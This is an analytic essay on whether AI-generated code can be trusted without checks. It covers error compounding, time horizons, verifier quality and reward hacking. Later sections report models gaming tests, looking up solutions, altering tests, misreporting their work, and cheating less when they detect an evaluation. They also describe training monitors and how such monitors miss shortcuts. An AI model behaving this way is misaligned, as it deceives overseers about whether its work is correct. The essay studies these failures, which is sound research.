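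Yang's explanation of the crossovers may matter more for reliability than the crossovers themselves. Training improved results on most hard problems, but 2% to 3% of the problems that the original model could sometimes solve dropped to no successes. For example, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times out of 128 and never solved the other. On the problems it could no longer solve, the model usually settled on a single wrong answer and repeated it. More than 99% of its responses ended normally with a clearly stated result, and the model still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from.

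Yang observed this in mathematics, and how often it happens in code is unknown. If it happened on 2% of a team's tasks, reliability could not rise above 98%, however much the model improved on the rest. Comparing repeated samples would not expose the errors, because the samples would agree on the wrong answer. An external test that covered the faulty behaviour would reject the program on the first run.

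## Whether random errors in long outputs set a limit

The repeated wrong answers that Yang found were specific to particular problems. According to an older argument, errors are unavoidable in any sufficiently long output, whatever the problem. If that is right, training can reduce errors only so far, and premise 2 fails.

### LeCun's argument

The argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Meta at the time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the output outside the correct tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

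P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

In LeCun's argument, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", meaning a move away from models that produce one token after another.

Under this formula, the probability of a correct answer falls to 50% at about 0.693/e tokens. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this is about 70 tokens when e is 1% and about 700 when e is 0.1%. At the lower rate, a 2,000-token source file would be correct 13.5% of the time. For 99.9% of such files to be correct, e would have to be about one in two million.

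In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces, LeCun writes that training can make e smaller but "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". LeCun also writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier way of training models on people's preferences, "may reduce e". The models have since improved a great deal, but PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025.

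Someone who wants to drop checks can accept a nonzero e as long as it is small compared with 1/n for the programs they actually use, and the formula allows that. The argument therefore proves impossibility only for programs of unlimited length. Whether it is a sound warning about ordinary programs depends on whether the formula describes real models.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Miranda accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

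The error rate per token is clearly not constant in code. Once a model has written `def square(x):` and started a new line, the indentation is almost certain, but the model could still write `x * 2` instead of `x * x`. Uneven rates alone don't make the whole program more likely to be correct. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token program each carry a 0.5% risk and the other 990 carry almost none, the program is right about 95% of the time, which is what the formula gives for the average rate. But uneven rates do change how risk grows with length. A single line that decides who can read a customer's records may add much more risk than another thousand tokens of routine code, so the number of difficult decisions is a better measure of exposure than the number of tokens.

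The assumption that errors are independent makes more difference. Suppose a model gets 1% of tokens wrong on average, but all its errors fall in the one output in ten where it has misread the request, and 10% of the tokens in those outputs are wrong. The other nine outputs in ten are then flawless, however long they are. If errors were independent at the same average rate, 0.004% of 1,000-token outputs would be flawless. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

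Sawtell-Rickson also tested recovery on a small scale by giving a Llama 3 model a sentence that named Mark Zuckerberg as the CEO of Apple. The model sometimes continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, and sometimes went along with the planted error. One prompt proves little about code, but it shows that a model can recover from a wrong token. Critics made the same point when LeCun's argument first circulated. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can state a wrong result and then correct it, so the probability of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer.

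A defender of the formula could answer that an error counts as leaving the correct tree only if no continuation can repair it, which makes recovery impossible by definition. But e is then far smaller than the rate at which the model writes something wrong. For a coding agent, e is close to zero until the very end, because the agent can repair almost anything before it submits the result, for example by deleting a bad file and starting again. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent submits with an error still in place.

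The most developed recent defence of the view that errors compound, Majumdar's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), drops the assumption that errors are independent. Majumdar argues that an error shifts the probabilities of every later token, because the model is then continuing from faulty text. Majumdar derives a failure probability of at least 1 − exp(−εL) for an output of L tokens, where ε is an error rate per token, and adds that the shift makes failure even more likely.

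The derivation requires every token to have an error probability of at least ε. The proposition as printed requires at most ε, but a model that never erred would also meet that condition, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Reversing the inequality fixes the derivation, but the proposition then assumes an error floor that training cannot lower, and whether such a floor exists is the question in dispute.

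Majumdar also expects errors to stay more local in code than in text such as poetry, because most tokens in a program depend mainly on their neighbours. The supporting measurements, which include two sets of short Python problems, cover stretches of 32 tokens, so they would not capture cases where a function in one file relies on a convention in another.

### A model with recovery

Miranda proposes to replace the formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, work that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and work that is off track gets back with probability r. If π is the probability of being on track at one step, then at the next step it is

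π′ = (1 − e)π + r(1 − π)

In the long run the two flows balance. The share that goes wrong at each step, eπ, equals the share that recovers, r(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. It no longer depends on length.

The result depends on the assumption that every error is equally repairable, but some errors are harder to repair than others. For example, a model that misreads the request may never encounter anything that exposes the mistake. The last column below therefore includes a third state, from which the model cannot recover, and one error in a hundred leads to it.

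| Steps | No recovery | All errors recoverable | 1 error in 100 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 95.2% | 36.7% |

In the last column, the decay is exponential again, but about a hundred times slower. This case seems to capture the disagreement better than either extreme. LeCun is right that errors that can't be repaired compound with length, though they may be a small fraction of all errors, as the critics argue.

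Even the middle column falls well short of the reliability needed to drop a check. At r = 0.2, a long-run figure of 99.9% needs e to be about 0.02%, fifty times lower. If e stays at 1%, no recovery rate is high enough, because even fixing every error at the next step gives only 99.0%. An agent can do better by reviewing its work after it finishes writing. Twenty more steps, with the same 20% chance of repair at each step and no new errors, would cut the off-track share from 4.8% to about 0.05%, but they would not fix the permanent errors.

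### Where the recovery comes from

For r to be above zero, something has to reveal the error. In programming, this is very often a compiler or a test, both of which are external checks. Miranda makes the same point about formal proof, where a checker such as Lean can reject a step and let the model try another. On this view, the useful comparison is between a language model with a verifier and one without, and LeCun's formula describes the one without.

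So the best reply to LeCun depends on verification. That isn't a problem for someone who only wants to drop human review or the final test run, since the agent still has the compiler and the existing tests while it works. But it is a problem for the strongest version of the thesis, in which the program is used exactly as sampled, because the model then has to recover from its errors by reasoning alone, without outside feedback.

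Training can raise r as well as lower e, a possibility LeCun's concession leaves out. RLEF rewarded models for revising a program after reading its error messages, and o3 learned to compare its fast programs with slow ones it had written itself. Both methods depend on running code. Majumdar, too, expects occasional verification to slow the build-up of errors, but only where checking a small part of the output can detect the fault. Such a check easily catches a type error, but not a function that works correctly and answers the wrong question. Whether a model can catch such mistakes by reviewing its own code is a separate question.

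### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Tokens are an awkward unit for testing this, since a single token is rarely right or wrong by itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured steps instead. It gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from carrying out a simple procedure many times.

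LeCun's formula can be rearranged to show that, if each step succeeds with probability p, a model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. The compounding that LeCun regards as fatal therefore also makes small improvements in p more valuable on long tasks. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a gain of less than a point on a benchmark of short tasks, but it increases the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% success rate from about 69 to about 693.

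In the experiments, p did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B, answering without any written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its total was correct less than half the time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. With an entirely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level in smaller models and close to perfect in the largest ones. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy fell in all of these models, and more errors made it fall further. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, which is the kind of dependence Majumdar worries about, and making the models bigger did not help.

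Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task rather than continue the text plausibly, or that the models may ignore their old answers because their earlier reasoning has been cut from the record. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the improvement.

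They then asked how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The right-hand column restates their results as an error rate, on the assumption that errors are independent:

| Model | Steps | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

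DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage more than six steps. All of these models are now more than a year old, and the results had already ruled out a minimum error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, on simple steps. Steps in software are seldom this simple, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. However, a model writing software doesn't need to add two thousand numbers itself, because it can write a correct loop once and the computer will repeat the addition without error.

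### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that corrects errors as they happen instead of waiting for a model with a lower error rate. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. Reasoning models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks.

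MAKER uses a separate model call for each move and includes only the information needed for that move, not a long history of earlier output. It samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. It also discards responses with warning signs such as incorrect formatting, because formatting errors often accompany reasoning errors. With these three measures, MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using fairly small models that do no extended reasoning.

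The arithmetic explains why voting works so well. If each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples agree on a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p = 99%, a single sample per move gives practically no chance of a perfect million-move run. With a margin of k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, and the run succeeds about a third of the time. With k = 4, the error rate drops to about one in a hundred million moves, and the run succeeds about 99% of the time. Each extra vote of margin divides the error rate by about 99, so the number of samples needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

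This is the clearest evidence for premise 2. A model can have a persistent error rate at each step without that rate limiting how long a task it can complete, and no outside judge is needed because all the votes come from the same model. But the conditions are strict. Meyerson and colleagues started with a known division into steps, and how to find a good division for a new task is an open question. They also counted two votes as equal only when the moves matched exactly. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so voting on code means comparing what programs do on chosen inputs, as OpenAI's selection procedure for o1-ioi did.

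Most importantly, voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. If each sample has a 40% chance of being correct and all the wrong samples agree on one mistake, requiring a four-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct result from 40% to about 17%. Voting filters out scattered errors, but it makes an error more likely to win when most samples share it, as with the single wrong answer that ProRL kept repeating in Yang's tests.

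### What time horizons imply about reliability

The puzzle and the running total are artificial tasks. The fullest data on how success falls with length in real software work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human rather than agent working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

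Toby Ord noticed that the early results looked like radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. If so, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. The horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, which is about a third for 80%, 1/70 for 99% and 1/700 for 99.9%.

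On its own, the good fit of a constant failure rate would support LeCun at the level of tasks. Ord took it as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, succeeding on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks when the predicted figure was about 6%. Ord warned that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

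The observed gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was wider than Ord's constant-risk model allows. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change over time. A shape parameter of 1 gives Ord's constant risk, and a value below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. The value was below 1 for every language model and for the humans, who came out at about 0.37. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put most agents at about 0.6.

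Falling risk raises success rates on long tasks but lowers them on short ones, because a curve with the same 50% point and a lower k has more early failures. At k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon.

The latest data make the difference concrete. METR published a new update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two curves imply the following:

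| Required success rate | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The bottom rows are extrapolations from fitted curves. METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data about as well as Hamilton's. Ord notes that its 99% horizon is twenty times longer, which in this example means about 40 minutes instead of two. The three curves agree where there are plenty of data but diverge at the low failure rates a team would need before it stopped checking. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

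Even the published time horizons depend on how they are estimated. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a far wider gap than a constant risk of failure would produce. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours after a correction in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that results become more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remain that models can't do.

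The trend favors the optimists. Under a constant risk of failure, a model's 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after its 50% horizon does. That takes three and a half years at one doubling every seven months, the pace when Ord wrote, and less than two years at one every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% ones have. If it is right, random failure looks more like a delay than a permanent limit, though the delay is long at 99.9% under the falling-risk curve.

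### Random errors and consistent ones

All of these curves model failure as random, but much of it isn't. METR runs each agent several times on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would have all had the same result on only about 3% of those tasks.

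This changes what the horizons mean for premise 2. An agent that fails a task on every run probably lacks a skill or misunderstands something, so an argument about accumulating slips doesn't apply. Differences in difficulty between tasks may also explain part of the falling risk. When some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easier ones remain, so the average risk falls even if agents never recover from mistakes. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. Further training may help a model complete the tasks it always fails, but more attempts, or votes among them, will not help.

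Models can also fail consistently on tasks that have no automatic score. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Randomness and error are different things, though people often treat the randomness of language models as the reason not to trust them. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token with the probability that the model gives it. At zero, it always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model is writing a function to square `x`, and after `return x *` it gives `2` a probability of 55% and `x` 45%. It will write the correct function 45% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. Another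 model might choose evenly between `x * x` and `x ** 2`, so its output would vary from run to run but always be correct.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds up a huge number of products to compute each token. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds those products. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then be different. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size, but this usually makes the model slower.

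Repeatability still helps a developer reproduce and study a fault. It also affects whether test results apply to regenerated code. A saved program that has passed its tests stays the same, however random the process that produced it, but those tests are little evidence about the next program the model writes from the same prompt. A team that keeps its prompts and regenerates the code for every release therefore has untested code each time. Fixing the arithmetic would help such a team only until somebody changed a word of the prompt or the provider updated the model.

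## What models learn when the tests used in training are incomplete

So far, a program has counted as a success when it passed a check. Premise 3 holds that a program passes the check used in training exactly when it does what the user needs, but real test suites don't meet that standard.

### One function and four tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The test suite expects False for 2022 and 2023 and True for 2024 and 2000. The model writes three versions:

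```python
def leap_a(y):
    return y % 2 == 0

def leap_b(y):
    return y % 4 == 0

def leap_c(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

The test suite rejects `leap_a`, which gets 2022 wrong. It accepts `leap_c`, which is correct, but it also accepts `leap_b`, which wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year.

If a GRPO step samples eight attempts, of which two are `leap_a`, three are `leap_b` and three are `leap_c`, each of the six passing programs gets an advantage of +0.58, whether it is right or wrong, and each `leap_a` gets −1.73. After enough steps, `leap_a` disappears and every attempt passes. The model then stops learning from this problem, although it still writes `leap_b` about half the time. If it had preferred the shorter `leap_b` from the start, training would have tended to strengthen that preference, because the more common program gets more of the positive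 updates.

A fifth test, for 1900, would separate the two versions, but somebody has to think of it.

The earlier formula for the correct share among accepted programs assumed that every correct program passes, but some tests reject correct code. If s is the share of correct programs that pass, with p still the share of programs that are correct and f the share of wrong ones that pass, the formula becomes

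P(correct, given a pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.6, s = 1 and f = 0.3, a batch of 100 programs contains 60 correct ones, which all pass, and 40 wrong ones, of which 12 pass. So 60 of the 72 passing programs are correct, or 83%.

Now train on the same tests. Assume that training removes failing programs and doesn't change the mix among passing ones:

| | Correct | Wrong but passing | Wrong and failing | f | Correct among passing |
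|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 12% | 28% | 0.30 | 83% |
| Half the failing programs gone | 70% | 14% | 16% | 0.46 | 83% |
| All the failing programs gone | 83% | 17% | 0% | 1 | 83% |

Training helps anyone who uses the code unchecked, because 83% of the model's programs are now correct instead of 60%. Running the same tests on the model's programs before training, and discarding the failures, would also have given 83%. The trained model's programs all pass those tests, so a team could drop them without losing anything, but one program in six would still be wrong. A different suite that let through only 30% of those wrong programs would raise the correct share of the programs it accepts to 94%.

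Results can also be worse than the table shows. If the model finds an easy way to pass the tests without solving the task, wrong programs that pass can become more common relative to correct ones. If they made up 40% of all programs, the pass rate would still be 100%, even though only 60% of programs would be correct, the same share as before training.

Results from agents suggest that another kind of check still helps. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes DeepSWE, an agent (not the benchmark of that name) trained with a test suite as its only reward. It solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, and 59% when two verifiers together chose among 16 attempts. One kind of verifier ran newly written tests that reproduced the bug, and the other scored the record of the agent's work without running anything. In an earlier experiment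 with 26 attempts per task, the two kinds reached 43.7% and 42.8% separately and 51.0% together, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

### What a verifier has to be good at

Wei's case for training on code started from the observation that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that coding agents are reversing this. Agents now produce elaborate solutions easily, and checking whether they do what the user wanted has become the harder task. Any verifier a developer can build is a stand-in for the user's intention, and the paper judges it by three qualities. A scalable verifier is practical to run on the enormous number of attempts in training, a faithful one reflects most of what the user wants, and a robust one stays accurate on unusual inputs and on code from a model being trained against it.

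| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | yes | only in part | fairly |
| Language model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Expert human reviewer | no | yes | yes |

In terms of the formula, a verifier is more faithful when f is lower and s is higher on ordinary code, and it is robust if f stays low as training continues. The team found no verifier with all three qualities, so it tried four kinds of reward, each on a different kind of work: tests for repairs to existing codebases, an interactive judge for web pages, user reactions for everyday programming, and an evaluating agent for whole projects.

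### Repairs: bad tasks and shortcuts

The repair tasks come from *SWE-Universe*, whose pipeline splits a past change to a public codebase into the fix and its tests. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The tests therefore detect the bug, but the written task may not specify what they require. Some instructions were a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked an unrelated feature or required a typo that the original programmer had made. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) also describes tests from real repositories as often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

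Tests like these lower s, the share of correct programs that pass. This does limited harm when the tests are used to decide which programs to accept. With s at 0.8 in the earlier example, the correct share of passing programs falls from 83% to 80%, and the team discards a fifth of its correct programs. But when the tests are used in training, the updates push the model away from correct code and towards whatever satisfies the tests.

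The Qwen team built an agent to find such tasks. It explores the codebase, runs commands, reads the tests, and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 95% for clarity but only 81% for the match between tests and instruction, even when the agent could see the original fix. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, while results on SWE-bench Verified were similar.

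The team also found that tasks a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be defective than tasks it usually solved. Premise 1 depends on finding harder training problems, but a developer who selects tasks for difficulty also selects for defective ones. The share of defective tasks among those selected grows as the model learns to solve the sound ones.

Even a well-matched test suite checks only the finished code, so an agent can pass by looking up the published fix, altering the tests, or tailoring its code to the tests it can read. The team removed later history from the codebases and cut off the network where tasks didn't need it, then reviewed a model's behaviour in training. Tailoring code to visible tests was the most common shortcut, appearing in 30% of runs, and those runs passed less often than average. Only about 4% of runs found an existing solution, but 72% of them passed,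 compared with 60% of all runs. These figures are correlations, and agents may use some shortcuts mainly when they are already failing, so a low pass rate doesn't prove that a shortcut was useless.

For the next experiment, the team added a monitor to training that compares the commands, network use and edits in each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward if any match. After every interval of training, a reviewing agent looks through recent attempts and adds recurring shortcuts to the list. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model's code passed the tests with a flagged shortcut, the share on which it passed without one, and, in the last column, the total.

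| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Passed, no shortcut flagged | Passed, shortcut flagged | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | no | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.8% |
| | yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.5% |
| | yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | no | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.0% |
| | yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.4% |
| Average | no | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.8% |
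| | yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the test results would have picked the wrong model. The unmonitored model's pass rate was almost eight points higher, but about 42% of its passing solutions involved a flagged shortcut, compared with 1% for the monitored model. Late in the unmonitored run, the rate of clean solutions dropped sharply, while the pass rate could stay high.

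The comparison somewhat favors the monitor. It counts every flagged solution as wrong, although the unmonitored model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. The monitor also helped define success, so a shortcut missing from its list would escape the penalty in training and then count as clean in the results. Training against a monitor can increase the share of cheating that it misses, just as training against tests increases f. But unlisted shortcuts would have to be very common to explain a twenty-point rise, so most of the improvement is probably real.

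### Work that tests barely cover

A web page can run without errors and still look broken or respond wrongly to a click. The Qwen team first had a language model score the source code and screenshots, but models trained with this kind of judge raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. Writing longer code did not help with another judge, which tested the page by using it. A planner lists clicks and keystrokes, a live browser carries them out, and a language model scores what happened. Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and code length stayed stable.

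For everyday programming, the team used about 125,000 recorded sessions between Alibaba's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next job. Faulty execution accounted for 57% of the negative replies and misunderstanding for 21%. A model trained with these labels scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% against 14.8% on an internal benchmark.

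The team calls users the most faithful verifiers, which seems right, but the signal exists because engineers looked at or ran the code and objected. A company that stopped checking would still hear about crashes, but it would learn of subtler errors, such as a function that treats 2100 as a leap year, much later or not at all.

Whole projects built from a written description are even harder to test, because no ready-made suite covers every way of building them. For these, the team used an agent that turns the description into a checklist, tests each item and gives an overall score. Early versions approved plausible code after only reading it, fixed bugs before grading the code, or explained away failing tests. The team checked the evaluator on sets of up to four candidate projects, using the original test suites as the standard. Better instructions raised the share of sets in which it picked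 the best candidate from 58% to 67%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 60%. The evaluator was modestly useful for filtering training data. A model trained on projects it approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on a random selection of the same size and 24.8 for one trained on the full collection, which was twice as large.

An evaluator that works for choosing among finished programs may also fail as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two models that predict, without running any code, whether an agent's fix is correct. The two were nearly equal at selecting fixes, raising success by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training improved smoothly with one as the reward and became unstable and collapsed with the other. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, while training uses the score of every attempt. The better reward model ranked a random correct attempt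 above a random wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the weaker model. The weaker model's confidence was also almost three times further from its actual accuracy than the better model's. A developer who wants to replace the acceptance check with a better training check may therefore need a better verifier for training than the acceptance check required.

### Is cheating becoming rarer?

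Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports how often the model cheated during training. Another Claude model reviewed a sample of episodes from every training step for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large family of agentic coding tasks, the new model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes. The rates for the earlier models Anthropic tested, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, were between 0.12% and 0.44%.

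Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the tasks the newest models shared, the reviewer flagged 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and the new model had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad behaviour often depends on context, and that differences between training tasks limit the comparison of models. Still, the gap between attempts and rewards suggests that the low success rate is due in good part to training environments where cheating seldom works. An agent working in a company's own codebase may face fewer obstacles to cheating.

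False reports have also declined. On a shared set of tasks, Opus 4.6's final account of its work plainly contradicted what it had done in 0.59% of episodes, compared with 0.18% for the new model.

The problem is worse for tasks where a model operates a graphical desktop. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments of this kind either rewarded shortcuts or made them possible, and it removed those environments from future runs. On new tasks designed to measure the effect, the finished model took such shortcuts about 15% of the time.

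Cheating rates also stay high when a task has no legitimate solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Opus 4.6 on 45%. A prompt that warned against cheating lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 20% and Opus 4.6's to 37.5%.

Newer models seem to cheat even less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that also finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

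But peralice also added a line to one prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one changed prompt. If the effect is general, some of the recent decline in cheating comes from models recognising tests and behaving better in them.

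Other evidence makes that a serious possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing a choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the results. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. On a software benchmark run by Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Fable 5 showed awareness of being in a benchmark in 49% of trials, and this tended to coincide with looking for shortcuts.

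Successful cheating in tests and training seems to be falling, though most of the figures concern one company's models and the rate in ordinary use is uncertain. Even if accurate, a rate of 0.06% is of little help in judging premise 3 as a whole, because it leaves out code that is wrong without any cheating. A model that writes `leap_b` hasn't looked anything up or touched the tests, so a classifier for cheating shouldn't flag it.

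### Whether the verifier has to keep improving

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as a model gets stronger. In its account, a verifier guides the model for a while, but the model then outgrows it or learns to exploit it, and training stalls until developers improve the verifier, which they have to keep doing indefinitely as the model improves.

Anthropic's trouble with desktop tasks is a good example, because the company had screened those environments with older models that were not capable enough to find the shortcuts a later model found. Anthropic has since written that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The Qwen team's own experiment is less direct support, because it compares a monitored run with an unmonitored one rather than an updated monitor with a fixed one. The verifier also doesn't always have to match the model in ability.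 Anthropic found that weaker models could uncover more of the same shortcuts when given much more computing time and better instructions.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a perfect verifier for all programs, but a verifier can still be sound if it rejects whatever it cannot decide, as a proof checker does.

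Someone who wants to drop acceptance checks can accept this whole conclusion and still hold that position, because the conclusion concerns the verifier used in training. Once training ends, the model's weights stop changing, so the verifier no longer has to keep up with the model. If developers have improved their checks enough by then, the finished model may write correct code without external verification. The monitored Qwen model, for example, keeps its gain without running the monitor again because the gain is stored in its weights.

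That reply is logically sound, but a developer still has to find out whether the checks were good enough. The training check can't show this. In the last row of the leap-year style table, every program passes and one in six is wrong. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that, for robots and other agents, a training reward is not an independent verifier and gains may come from exploiting that reward. A developer needs a check that wasn't used in training, at least on a sample of the model's work.

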